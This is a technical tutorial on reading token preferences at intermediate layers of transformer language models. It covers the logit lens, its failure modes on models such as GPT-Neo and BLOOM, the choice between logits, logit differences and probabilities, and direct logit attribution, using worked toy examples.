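# Measuring Token Preferences Across Layers in Language Models: The Logit Lens and Its Alternatives

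## How a language model scores tokens, layer by layer

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers and produce these probabilities only after the last one. Researchers often want to know which tokens the model favors at earlier layers. For example, they may ask whether the correct token already ranked first at layer 15, or whether a different token ranked first there and dropped later. To find out, they have to turn the transformer's internal numbers at layer 15 into a preference among tokens, and there is more than one reasonable way to do that.

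### From a prompt to a hidden state

A tokenizer, a fixed program that runs before the network, typically cuts the prompt "The capital of France is" into five tokens: "The", " capital", " of", " France" and " is". The leading space belongs to the token, so " Paris" and "Paris" are separate entries in the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens the model can handle, and get separate scores. The tokenizer splits rarer words into several tokens. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, count four tokens for "Colosseum" in the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

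The network looks up a vector for each token, and that vector is the starting value of the token's hidden state. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers each, according to Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*. Every layer computes two updates and adds both to the hidden state:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ. The attention update brings in information from hidden states at the same and earlier positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network inside each layer, and its update depends only on the current position.

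Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than overwriting it, so the hidden state after any layer is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) made this the standard picture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and called the running sum the residual stream, another name for the hidden state. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

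The relevant position in the example prompt is the last one, " is". Its starting vector encodes little more than the word itself. Attention has to bring over relevant information from " capital" and " France", and by the final layer the vector at " is" has to yield a high score for " Paris". The model also makes a prediction at each of the other four positions, so a full record of one run is a grid with a column for every token and a row for every layer.

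Some recent models depart from this simple sum. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, DeepSeek V4 keeps four parallel hidden states per token and merges them just before the final step. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes the "attention residuals" in Kimi K3, a 93-layer model from Moonshot, as connections across layers with learned weights. Before scoring tokens at a layer in models like these, a researcher must decide which vector counts as the hidden state there.

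### From a hidden state to probabilities

After the last layer, the model computes its output at each position with one formula:

p = softmax(W_U norm(h_L))

L is the number of layers, so h_L is the hidden state after the last of them.

The function norm is the final normalization. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two common versions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Both remove the effect of the vector's overall size, which matters when comparing layers because hidden states in modern transformers grow with depth (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*,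 2026).

W_U is the unembedding matrix. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying a row by the normalized hidden state, entry by entry, and summing gives that token's score, or logit. (Some models also add a fixed offset per token.) Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

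p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result p is a list of positive numbers that add up to one. For the sister prompt "The capital of Germany is", *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) give the pattern to expect from a good model: the highest probability for "Berlin", a much smaller one for "Bonn" and a smaller one still for "Paris".

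Suppose a toy model has hidden states with two entries instead of thousands, a vocabulary of only " Paris", " the" and " Lyon", and RMSNorm with all learned weights equal to one. If the last hidden state is (1, 7), its root mean square is 5, so normalization gives (0.2, 1.4). If the row of W_U for " Paris" is (1, 2), its logit is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.4 = 3. With rows (3, 1) for " the" and (−2, 1) for " Lyon", the other two logits are 2 and 1. Exponentiating the logits gives about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.67 for " Paris", 0.24 for " the" and 0.09 for " Lyon".

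### Why layer 15 has no ready answer

The model applies this formula only to h_L, so it computes no logits at layer 15 that would show its token preferences. But h_15 has the same number of entries as h_L, so a researcher can apply the same formula to it, a method called the logit lens. How much the result means is harder to determine, because two facts about transformers support opposite answers.

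Each layer adds its output to a running sum. If layer 15 adds a vector that lines up with the " Paris" row of W_U, that vector stays in the sum and directly raises the final logit of " Paris", whatever later layers add. Ferrando and colleagues write the final logits as a sum of contributions from the starting vector, each part of each attention layer, and each MLP. This is exact apart from normalization, whose scale factor depends on the whole sum. So a middle layer's hidden state is in some sense a partial total of the final score.

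The other is training, which compares the final distribution with the token that came next and changes the lower layers only through their effect on that distribution. Nothing in training rewards h_15 for giving sensible scores through W_U. *LLM Microscope* (2025) gives this as the reason middle hidden states often don't match the unembedding matrix. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, limits its readings to the last ten layers for the same reason.

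Elhage and colleagues found that the starting vectors and the unembedding matrix mostly involve a fairly small fraction of the hidden state's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. A hidden state could carry " Paris" in those other dimensions, and applying W_U would barely raise the token's score until a later layer moved the information into the dimensions W_U uses. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls the tendency of layers to represent the same feature in different ways "representational drift."

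*LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) applies the output formula at every layer of Pythia-70M, an open model with six layers, to the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". In the fully trained model, the top token at the last position was "business" at layer 3, "capital" at layer 4 and "Tokyo" at layers 5 and 6, though "Tokyo" had a probability of only about 8% even at layer 6. These results are compatible with the model retrieving the fact at layer 5, but equally with layer 3 already holding something specific to Tokyo in a form that multiplying by W_U does not reveal.

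### The readout and the measure

A researcher studying token preferences at middle layers must choose a readout and a measure. The readout is the rule that turns a hidden state into one score per token. The measure is the number the researcher computes from those scores, such as a logit, a probability or a rank.

Go back to the toy model, and suppose that halfway up the stack the hidden state was (5, 5), to which the later layers added (−4, 2). Applying the output formula at both points gives:

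| Token | Row of W_U | Middle logit | Middle probability | Last logit | Last probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Paris" | (1, 2) | 3 | 0.27 | 3 | 0.67 |
| " the" | (3, 1) | 4 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.24 |
| " Lyon" | (−2, 1) | −1 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.09 |

The logit of " Paris" is 3 in both places, but its probability more than doubles because the logit of " the" has fallen. Using the same readout, a researcher who tracked the logit would report no change in " Paris" over the upper half of the model, while one who tracked the probability would report a large gain.

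Changing the readout can even change which token scores higher. Suppose that the later layers add (−3, 1) on average over many prompts. A readout that adds this average to the middle layer's hidden state before applying the formula turns (5, 5) into (2, 6). The logit is then about 3.1 for " Paris" and 2.7 for " the", so " Paris" now scores higher at the middle layer even though the model's hidden state there is the same.

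Published work varies one choice or the other. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, checks whether a given name is among the 100 highest-scoring tokens in vocabularies of 128,256 to 262,144 tokens. It computes the scores twice, once with the plain output formula and once with a version that first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix estimating the average effect of the remaining layers.

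*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) uses one readout to compare two measures of confidence in models that detect fake news by answering A or B. The first is the probability of the top token in the whole vocabulary, and the second is the probability of A or B after rescaling those two to sum to one. For the large effects, the choice of measure changed the gap between confidence and accuracy by at most about 0.05, but the direction of one small effect was not robust to this choice. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word rather than A or B, so the whole-vocabulary measure there often does not reflect confidence in an answer.

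Two common measures describe a whole distribution instead of a single token. Entropy is a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the toy model, entropy is 0.61 at the middle layer and 0.83 at the last layer, against a maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. The middle layer's distribution is therefore more concentrated, but on a token that the model ends up ranking second. Low entropy at a middle layer does not mean that the layer agrees with the final output.

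KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) does address agreement. It measures how far a distribution q is from a reference distribution p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

With the last layer as p and the middle layer as q, the three terms are about 0.61, −0.27 and 0.26, which add up to 0.60. Identical distributions would give zero. Swapping the two layers gives 0.53, so a reported KL divergence is ambiguous unless the reader knows which distribution was p.

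### Three questions about a middle layer

People who ask what a model prefers at layer 15 may have quite different things in mind.

Researchers may want to know what the model would output if it stopped at a given layer. This needs a stopping rule, and the usual one, which *What do your logits know?* (2026) states explicitly, is that later layers add nothing to the hidden state. Under that rule, the plain output formula gives the answer by definition. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the formula for this purpose, because it studies how close each layer is to a state that yields the answer directly. A readout trained to anticipate the later layers would not suit that study, since it estimates what the hidden state will become.

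Or they may want to know what information about the candidate tokens is present at layer 15, in any form. A low score is weak evidence that the information is absent. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it prompts that asked for the opposite of a word, and examined the hidden state of that word. At layer 4, their more elaborate readout, which allows for the average effect of later layers, ranked the word only about 200th. Yet when they replaced that token's entire hidden state with one from a prompt containing a different word, the model gave the opposite of the new word 80% of the time. The hidden state therefore contained the word's identity, even though the readout did not reveal it.

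Finally, researchers may want to know what at layer 15 will affect the later output. A readout alone can't show this, because reading a hidden state doesn't change the computation. Researchers have to change something and see whether the output changes too. One method, activation patching, replaces a hidden state with one from another run, as in the experiment with opposites. A narrower edit changes only the part of the hidden state that corresponds to one word.

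Zahedi and colleagues used the narrower kind on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They read "Texas" from the hidden states of two tokens, "Dallas" and the final "is". Swapping "Texas" for "California" at "Dallas" changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Over a larger set of such questions, swaps at the city's token could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time. Edits at the final token showed that the model was not using the state's name there.

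## The logit lens

The logit lens scores tokens at a middle layer with the formula that the model uses only at its last layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it under that name in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using OpenAI's GPT-2. A few months earlier, Kao, Wu and colleagues had tried much the same thing on BERT, a model that fills in missing words, in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020). They found that BERT's output layer could reconstruct the input sentence from any hidden layer, although it had received only the last one in training.

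### The method, step by step

The version of GPT-2 in nostalgebraist's plots has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The standard procedure for reading layer ℓ at one position in a text is:

1. Run the model on the text as usual and save the hidden state h_ℓ at that position.
2. Apply the model's final normalization to h_ℓ.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives 50,257 logits.
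4. Sort the logits to find the highest-scoring tokens, or apply softmax to get probabilities.

This needs no training.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues describe the logit lens as setting to zero everything that the later layers would add to h_ℓ.

GPT-2 uses one matrix to turn tokens into starting vectors and the transpose of that matrix to turn the last hidden state into logits. nostalgebraist calls this matrix a "dictionary" between tokens and vectors. It gives sensible translations at the bottom of the stack, where the vectors are the input tokens, and at the top, where they are predictions, so it was natural to try it on the layers in between. However, *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that sharing one matrix shapes the token vectors more for output than for input.

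### What it showed on GPT-2

The main test text was part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, and nostalgebraist plotted the readings in three ways.

One plot showed the top-scoring token at each layer. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers usually gave words of roughly the right kind, then better guesses. After "an aut", for example, an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers switched to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early guess was "million" and the model's final prediction was a comma, but the real next word was "billion". So the readings converge on the model's final prediction, whether or not it is right.

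Another plot showed the rank at every layer of the token that ended up first. This reveals progress that the top guess alone doesn't show, since a token ranked third out of 50,257 is already close to first. In most cases, the token that ended up first ranked high by the middle layers.

The word "plasma" was an exception. The prompt contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to the last word, which the model had to supply. GPT-2 got it right, but "plasma" ranked poorly until the last few layers. That surprised nostalgebraist, because the repetition is obvious. The logit lens can't show whether the model copies the word from the earlier position only in those last layers or copies it sooner in a form that W_U doesn't pick up.

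The remaining plot showed the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one. The divergence was far too large for the plot's scale before any layer had acted, then shrank fairly smoothly from the first layer onwards. After a single layer, the hidden state already resembled the output more than the input did. The first version of the post concluded that GPT-2 discards its input immediately and uses the remaining layers to refine a prediction.

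A commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that KL divergence isn't a distance. It is asymmetric and doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A layer can therefore be close to both the input and the output, and the plot doesn't trace a path with a jump at the start. In an addendum, nostalgebraist accepted the point and plotted the divergence from the input instead. This plot still jumped after the first layer, but far less. At later layers, the input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands, far from the top but well above the middle of the vocabulary.

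The first "plasma" in the prompt stayed unusually high at its own position. The post suggests that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but it gives a counterexample from the GPT-3 abstract, where the tokens "G" and "PT" were not well preserved.

*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) computes the KL divergence between neighboring layers in both directions and averages the two values, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the layers. For the toy model's middle and last layers, averaging 0.60 and 0.53 would give 0.57. The average still doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

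### Why it works at all

The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work at middle layers. nostalgebraist illustrated this with a thought experiment in which every layer first rotates the hidden state by an arbitrary angle, then does its usual work in the rotated coordinates. No information is lost and the model's output is the same, but multiplying a middle hidden state by W_U now gives meaningless logits.

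In the toy model, the last hidden state, (1, 7), gives logits of 3 for " Paris", 2 for " the" and 1 for " Lyon". Rotating this vector by 90 degrees gives (−7, 1), and the same formula then gives logits of −1, −4 and 3. " Lyon" now ranks first, even though a later layer could rotate the vector back and recover " Paris" perfectly.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) carried out something close to this thought experiment in *SliceGPT*, while looking for ways to shrink models. They proved that rotating the hidden states throughout a transformer leaves its output unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match. The proof requires RMSNorm, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Ashkboos and colleagues therefore first convert LayerNorm models to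 an equivalent RMSNorm form.

If the rotation is the same everywhere, W_U rotates too and the logit lens gives the same scores as before. A different rotation at each block would distort those scores. Ashkboos and colleagues kept the model's output unchanged under such rotations, but to do so they had to insert an extra matrix into the path that carries the hidden state past each block. An ordinary transformer has no matrix there, because each block only adds its output to the hidden state.

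This is where nostalgebraist's explanation begins. It has two premises:

- Each layer adds to a shared vector, so the easiest thing for a layer to do is leave the existing coordinates alone.
- Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favors many small changes over one big one.

If both hold, the hidden state should change gradually from layer to layer and keep roughly the same coordinate system, as the logit lens requires.

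The first premise is true of the architecture. Layers add their updates to a shared vector, so rotating that vector takes a large update. To turn (1, 7) into (−7, 1), a layer has to add (−8, −6), an update of length 10 to a vector of length about 7. But a layer can still make an update that large, and addition alone can't be enough to make the lens work. GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT also add their updates to a shared vector, and the lens does badly on all of them.

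As an illustration of the second premise, if a weight of 12 in one layer could be replaced by a weight of 3 in each of four layers, the penalty would fall from 144 (12²) to 36 (4 × 3²). Real layers are not interchangeable in this way, so this arithmetic does not establish whether trained models change their hidden states gradually.

Belrose and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, so that the next layer received the hidden state without the removed layer's update. Removing the first layer did serious damage, but removing any other layer barely changed how well the model predicted text. So a layer can generally use a hidden state from one step earlier than usual. The logit lens is a much larger change, since it removes all the remaining layers at once.

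In the other experiment, they compared each layer's update with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would worsen the prediction fastest. At every layer, the cosine similarity between the two was negative at least 95% of the time, which fits the idea of step-by-step refinement. But its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, where 1 would mean perfect alignment. Although this is much more than chance in a space with over eight million dimensions, most of each update does something other than directly improve the prediction.

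Change is also less gradual in some layers than in others. The first layer is an exception in both GPT-2 and Pythia, and *Variable-Width Transformers* finds that the decoded distribution changes rapidly again in the final layers. These experiments support gradual change, but they don't show that weight decay causes it, because none of them compares models trained with and without weight decay.

Even if the coordinates change gradually, they can change a lot over the whole depth of a model. A 48-layer model could rotate its hidden state by 90 degrees by turning it less than two degrees per layer. Hidden states in adjacent layers would be very similar, but W_U would still fail on the early layers. I think this is the main weakness in the original argument, which supports reading layers near the top much better than it supports reading layer 5.

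Direct measurements give mixed evidence on whether the coordinates stay consistent across layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found strong continuity in individual entries of the hidden state from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of hidden states (which directions vary most and vary together) across the layers of Pythia-12B. The covariances matched less the further apart two layers were, and the last layer often differed sharply from those before it. Ashkboos and colleagues likewise found that the main directions of variation differed between blocks.

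This drift is weaker evidence against the lens than it seems, because the directions that vary most can change when layers add new information, even if the direction for " Paris" stays the same. That direction could also change, though, since only the last layers have to align with W_U (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026).

### Where it fails

The lens is least reliable in early layers, even on GPT-2. This may be because the coordinates drift, or because there is no prediction to read yet. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* summarizes earlier work that divides a model's depth into four phases. The model first joins pieces of words together, then builds up features of the text, then assembles candidate next tokens, and finally sharpens the choice among them. On that account, the lens can give a strange top token at an early layer because the model hasn't begun to choose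 the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* attributes the problem to drifting coordinates, and its Jacobian lens corrects for their average change.

On some models the lens fails through most of the stack. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and tried a variant that keeps the last layer:

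logits = W_U norm(h_ℓ + F_L(h_ℓ))

Here F_L(h_ℓ) is the update that the last layer computes when it receives h_ℓ directly. Belrose and colleagues found this variant only partly successful. On their example text, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, whereas a trained correction did.

The logit lens fails in a different way on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of their layers, the token it ranks first is often the input token at that position instead of a plausible next token. A researcher who didn't know this could mistake a high score for a confident prediction, when it mostly reflects the input.

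Commenters on the forum post *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* found a likely part of the explanation for GPT-Neo. In the 125M version, the token vectors share a large constant offset: their average length is 11.4, and the length of their mean is 11. Write the vector for token i as c + u_i, where c is the offset and u_i is what distinguishes the token. If the same vectors serve as the rows of W_U, then scoring token j against the starting vector of token i gives, before normalization:

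(c + u_i) · (c + u_j) = c·c + u_i·c + c·u_j + u_i·u_j

The first two terms are the same for every candidate j, so softmax ignores them. The term c·u_j gives each candidate a fixed bonus or penalty regardless of the input, and with c this long, it can outweigh the last term, which does depend on the input. This matches one commenter's finding that the lens, applied to the starting vectors, nearly always returned the input token on GPT-2 but always returned the same token whatever the input on GPT-Neo.

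The calculation covers only the starting vectors, so it doesn't prove that the offset causes the failures in higher layers. Another commenter guessed that GPT-Neo was unusual because it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

### Choices that change the result

Two papers can both report "the logit lens at layer 15" and have computed different things.

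Formulas for the lens differ most often in normalization. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, writes the lens as W_U h_ℓ, without normalization. In the toy model, that changes the middle layer's logits from 3, 4 and −1 to 15, 20 and −5. The order is the same, but the probability of " the" rises from 0.73 to 0.99. Leaving out normalization can therefore make a layer look far more certain than the standard formula would.

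The learned weights inside the normalization can also change the order. The toy model set both to one. With weights of 0.5 and 1.5, the middle hidden state would give 3.5 for " Paris" and 3.0 for " the", putting " Paris" first. This matters for the original plots because nostalgebraist took the vectors after normalization but before the learned scaling. Researchers now usually apply the complete final normalization.

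Belrose and colleagues designed their analysis for architectures that normalize a copy of the hidden state before each attention or MLP step and leave the running sum unchanged, as most current models do. Some older models normalize the sum itself after each update, so their hidden states are not simple running totals. Belrose and colleagues excluded OPT-350M for this reason.

The hidden state can also be read at more than one point within a layer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied why models miscount letters, using prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". They read the hidden state just before attention and just before the MLP in each layer. They traced part of the failure to the MLPs in the last two layers, which suppress the correct answer. A reading before one of these MLPs can therefore favor the correct answer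 when a reading after it does not, even though both have the same layer number. Reading before attention at layer 15 is also the same as reading the output of layer 14, so a difference in labeling can look like a difference in results.

The last choice is the token position. The reading at each position relates most directly to the token that follows it, so the end of the prompt is the natural place to look for an answer. Readings at other positions can also show what the model associates with the text, even when they don't predict the next token. Lincroft and colleagues show a reading from "The Eiffel Tower is in", taken at "Tower" in layer 20. "France" ranks first and "Paris" third, although the next word in the prompt is "is". Averaging readings over positions would mix these associations with next-token predictions.

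### Reading updates instead of totals

The same multiplication can also be applied to what a layer adds. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) used it on MLP updates. Each update is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, 3,072 per layer in the smallest GPT-2, and the input determines only the weights. Multiplying one of these vectors by W_U shows which tokens it promotes. The top tokens for one vector included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

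Graduate students looked for common themes in the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each sampled vector. In GPT-2, they could assign 37% of the tokens to a theme, compared with 16% for random vectors. Complete MLP updates were harder to interpret, with only about 12% of tokens fitting a theme, excluding punctuation and very common words.

Geva and colleagues left normalization out of their derivation but checked separately that their findings held with it. They also tested whether the readings matched what the vectors do. Increasing the weights of ten vectors, chosen to steer GPT-2 away from toxic language, cut the toxicity of its text by almost half.

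## Logits, logit differences and probabilities

The logit lens turns a single hidden state of GPT-2 into 50,257 logits. To track the model's preference between "Paris" and "Rome" across layers, a researcher has to reduce each layer's logits to one number. Between two layers, one common measure can stay flat while another rises more than a hundredfold.

### Five measures

Write z_a for the logit of token a, and Z for the sum of exp(z_j) over every token j in the vocabulary.

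| Measure | Formula | Tokens whose logits affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | z_a | a alone |
| Logit difference | z_a − z_b | a and b |
| Probability | exp(z_a) / Z | the whole vocabulary |
| Log-probability | z_a − ln Z | the whole vocabulary |
| Restricted probability | exp(z_a) / Σ_k exp(z_k), summed over the candidates k | the candidates |

A single logit does not account for competing tokens and has no natural zero point. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies both exp(z_a) and Z by e^5, so the probabilities stay the same. The baseline can also move between layers. A vector c shared by every row of W_U, like the offset in GPT-Neo's token vectors, adds c · norm(h) to every logit, and this term changes with the hidden state. The logit of "Paris" could therefore rise for ten layers only because every logit was rising. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*,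 report that single logits still tend to work in practice, and suggest centering the logits on zero to remove shared movement.

A token's probability has a fixed scale from 0 to 1 but depends on the logits of all the other tokens. Log-probability carries the same information on a scale where equal steps mean equal ratios of probability, so a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1. Log-probability can't go above zero, so it levels off once a token has most of the probability.

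Subtracting one log-probability from another removes the dependence on Z:

ln(p_a / p_b) = (z_a − ln Z) − (z_b − ln Z) = z_a − z_b

The logit difference is therefore the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. If w_a and w_b are the two tokens' rows of W_U, then

z_a − z_b = (w_a − w_b) · norm(h)

plus a constant in models that add a fixed offset per token. Anything that all the rows share drops out, including the vector c. What remains is the position of the normalized hidden state along a single direction, w_a − w_b.

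Exponentiating the logit difference between two tokens gives the odds of one over the other. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) measures a model's preference for the correct label over the other as a difference in log-probability, so a difference of 2 means the correct label is about seven times as likely. Exponentiating a change in the difference gives the factor by which the odds are multiplied. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), adding a vector to the hidden states of a small Qwen model raised its preference for long-term over short-term options by 1.22, which the paper translates into odds about 3.4 times higher.

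With only two candidates, the restricted probability is the logit difference squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

p_a / (p_a + p_b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_a − z_b)))

With three or more candidates it depends on all of their logits, but still on nothing outside the set.

### Paris and Rome at two layers

Suppose that at layer 10 "Paris" has a logit of 4 and "Rome" has a logit of 2, and the exponentials of all the other logits add up to e^9, or about 8,103. Exponentiating 4 and 2 gives about 55 and 7, so Z is about 8,165 and the probability of "Paris" is 55 / 8,165, or about 0.007.

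At layer 30 the two logits are 12 and 10, and the rest of the vocabulary is unchanged. The exponentials are now about 162,755 and 22,026. Z has grown to about 192,884, and the probability of "Paris" is 0.84. The last column of the table shows the effect of doubling all the logits at layer 30.

| Measure | Layer 10 | Layer 30 | Layer 30, logits doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Paris" | 4 | 12 | 24 |
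| Logit of "Rome" | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Logit difference | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Restricted probability of "Paris" | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Log-probability of "Paris" | −5.01 | −0.17 | −0.02 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.007 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Probability of "Rome" | 0.0009 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Between layers 10 and 30, the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" both rose by a factor of about 126, so the odds between them stayed the same. Both cities gained on the rest of the vocabulary. Computation below layer 10 had already set the preference between the two cities, and the later layers may have determined that a city should come next. The probability of "Paris" combines these two developments, so someone who plotted it alone might wrongly conclude that the preference for Paris over Rome arose between layers 10 and 30.

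The logit difference, by contrast, doesn't show how probable the two tokens are overall. At layer 10, "Paris" and "Rome" have a logit difference of 2 but together have less than 1% of the probability. Any two tokens have some logit difference at every layer, even when the prompt is unrelated to both. A steady lead for "Paris" in the early layers may therefore reflect a real early preference or just a general tendency of W_U to score "Paris" above "Rome", and the logit difference alone can't distinguish the two.

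Subtracting the two probabilities instead of the logits is a common compromise. Here the difference grows from 0.006 to 0.73. It reflects the change that the logit difference misses, but it doesn't show whether the balance between the candidates shifted or the other tokens in the vocabulary lost probability.

### When all the logits grow together

The logit difference and the restricted probability both depend on the overall scale of the logits as well as on how the candidates compare. Doubling all the logits keeps the tokens in the same order, but it raises a logit difference of 2 to 4. The odds then go from about 7 to 1 to about 55 to 1, and the restricted probability goes from 0.88 to 0.98.

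Doubling the logits at layer 10 instead would have the same effect on those two measures, but the effect on the full probability depends on how the total of e^9 is divided among the other tokens. If nearly all of it comes from one token with a logit of 9, doubling cuts the probability of "Paris" from 0.007 to about 0.00005. If it comes from about 8,100 tokens with logits of 0, doubling leaves their logits at 0 and raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.27. So "Paris" can have a probability of 0.007 when it is far behind another token or when it is the top token in the vocabulary.

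The scale of the logits can greatly affect the probabilities in a real model. In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) divided GPT-2's final logits by a constant. As they raised the constant from 0.1 to 2.5, the average probability of the top token fell from about 0.95 to about 0.02, even though dividing by a positive constant never changes the order of the tokens.

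The scale of the logits can also change between layers. This happens most simply when a researcher leaves out the final normalization, because the logits then grow with the hidden state. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the hidden state's length grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B across the layers it analyzes. If a hidden state grew 4.3 times longer without changing direction, an unnormalized logit difference of 2 would become 8.6, and the restricted probability would rise from 0.88 to 0.9998.

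Normalization fixes the overall size of the vector, but not how much of it lies in directions that affect the logits through W_U. Suppose a layer writes a large vector into the other directions, doubling the root mean square of the hidden state. The normalization then divides by twice as much, so every logit halves. If a later layer cancels that vector, every logit doubles again. A plot of the logit difference between Paris and Rome would show both changes, even though neither layer wrote anything that favors one token over the other. Some neurons in trained models adjust the model's confidence in roughly this way.

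*What do your logits know?* describes the typical logit-lens trajectory as a shift from diffuse early predictions to sharp final ones. Any logit difference should therefore grow somewhat even if the model's relative preference stays the same. A quick check is to compute the same measure for pairs of tokens unrelated to the prompt. If their logit differences grow at the same rate as the one between "Paris" and "Rome", the growth is probably not specific to that pair.

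### Splitting a logit difference among layers and heads

Logit differences have one practical advantage that probabilities lack, which is that they add up. With RMSNorm, let s be the root mean square of the last hidden state and γ the vector of learned weights. If c runs over the starting vector and every attention and MLP update, then

z_a − z_b = Σ_c (w_a − w_b) · (γ ⊙ c) / s

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Each term is the direct contribution of one component to the model's preference for a over b. This is direct logit attribution, which *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents as an extension of the logit lens from whole hidden states to single components. The split can go further: an attention layer's update is a sum over its heads (parallel units that each move information between positions), and a head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to.

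In the toy model, the row for " Paris" minus the row for " the" is (−2, 1), and s is 5 at the last layer. The state halfway up, (5, 5), contributes (−10 + 5) / 5 = −1 to the logit difference, which favors " the". The later layers' update, (−4, 2), contributes (8 + 2) / 5 = 2, which favors " Paris". The total is 1, which matches the difference between the final logits, 3 and 2.

Gao and Gao used this kind of accounting on models with three to four billion parameters that learn made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar" from examples in the prompt. On each prompt, the contributions of all heads and MLPs summed to within 0.05 of the answer's logit. No single head contributed more than 0.2, so a preference of 1.3 had to come from at least seven heads.

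A component's net contribution can also conceal larger contributions that offset each other. In one case from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the last layer added only 0.7 to the logit difference. Split into interpretable features, that figure included +3.5 from features related to verifying and checking, most of which was canceled by other features, including those for "assume" and similar verbs.

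The equation is exact for the run that produced s, but s depends on every component. If one more component added an identical copy of the toy model's last state, (1, 7), the state would become (2, 14), s would double to 10, and every logit would stay the same. Direct logit attribution would still credit the new component with 0.5, half of the total difference, even though it didn't change the logits. *READ* (2026) raises this objection for a video classifier, where the part of the readout direction that can't affect the logit came to 32–44% of the whole. It instead follows the hidden state as each block's update is gradually added and averages the logit's sensitivity along the way. A single measurement at the end would be too crude, because the median block moves the hidden state by 24% of its length and the first block by 97%.

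A bigger limitation is that the equation measures only direct effects. A head in layer 5 affects the output mostly through what later layers do with its result. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that a later head can amplify or cancel the earlier head's contribution, so the direct score may even have the wrong sign. A later MLP can also turn something unrelated to the answer's row of W_U into something that matches it, and the direct score then misses the earlier head entirely. Both problems are worst for early layers.

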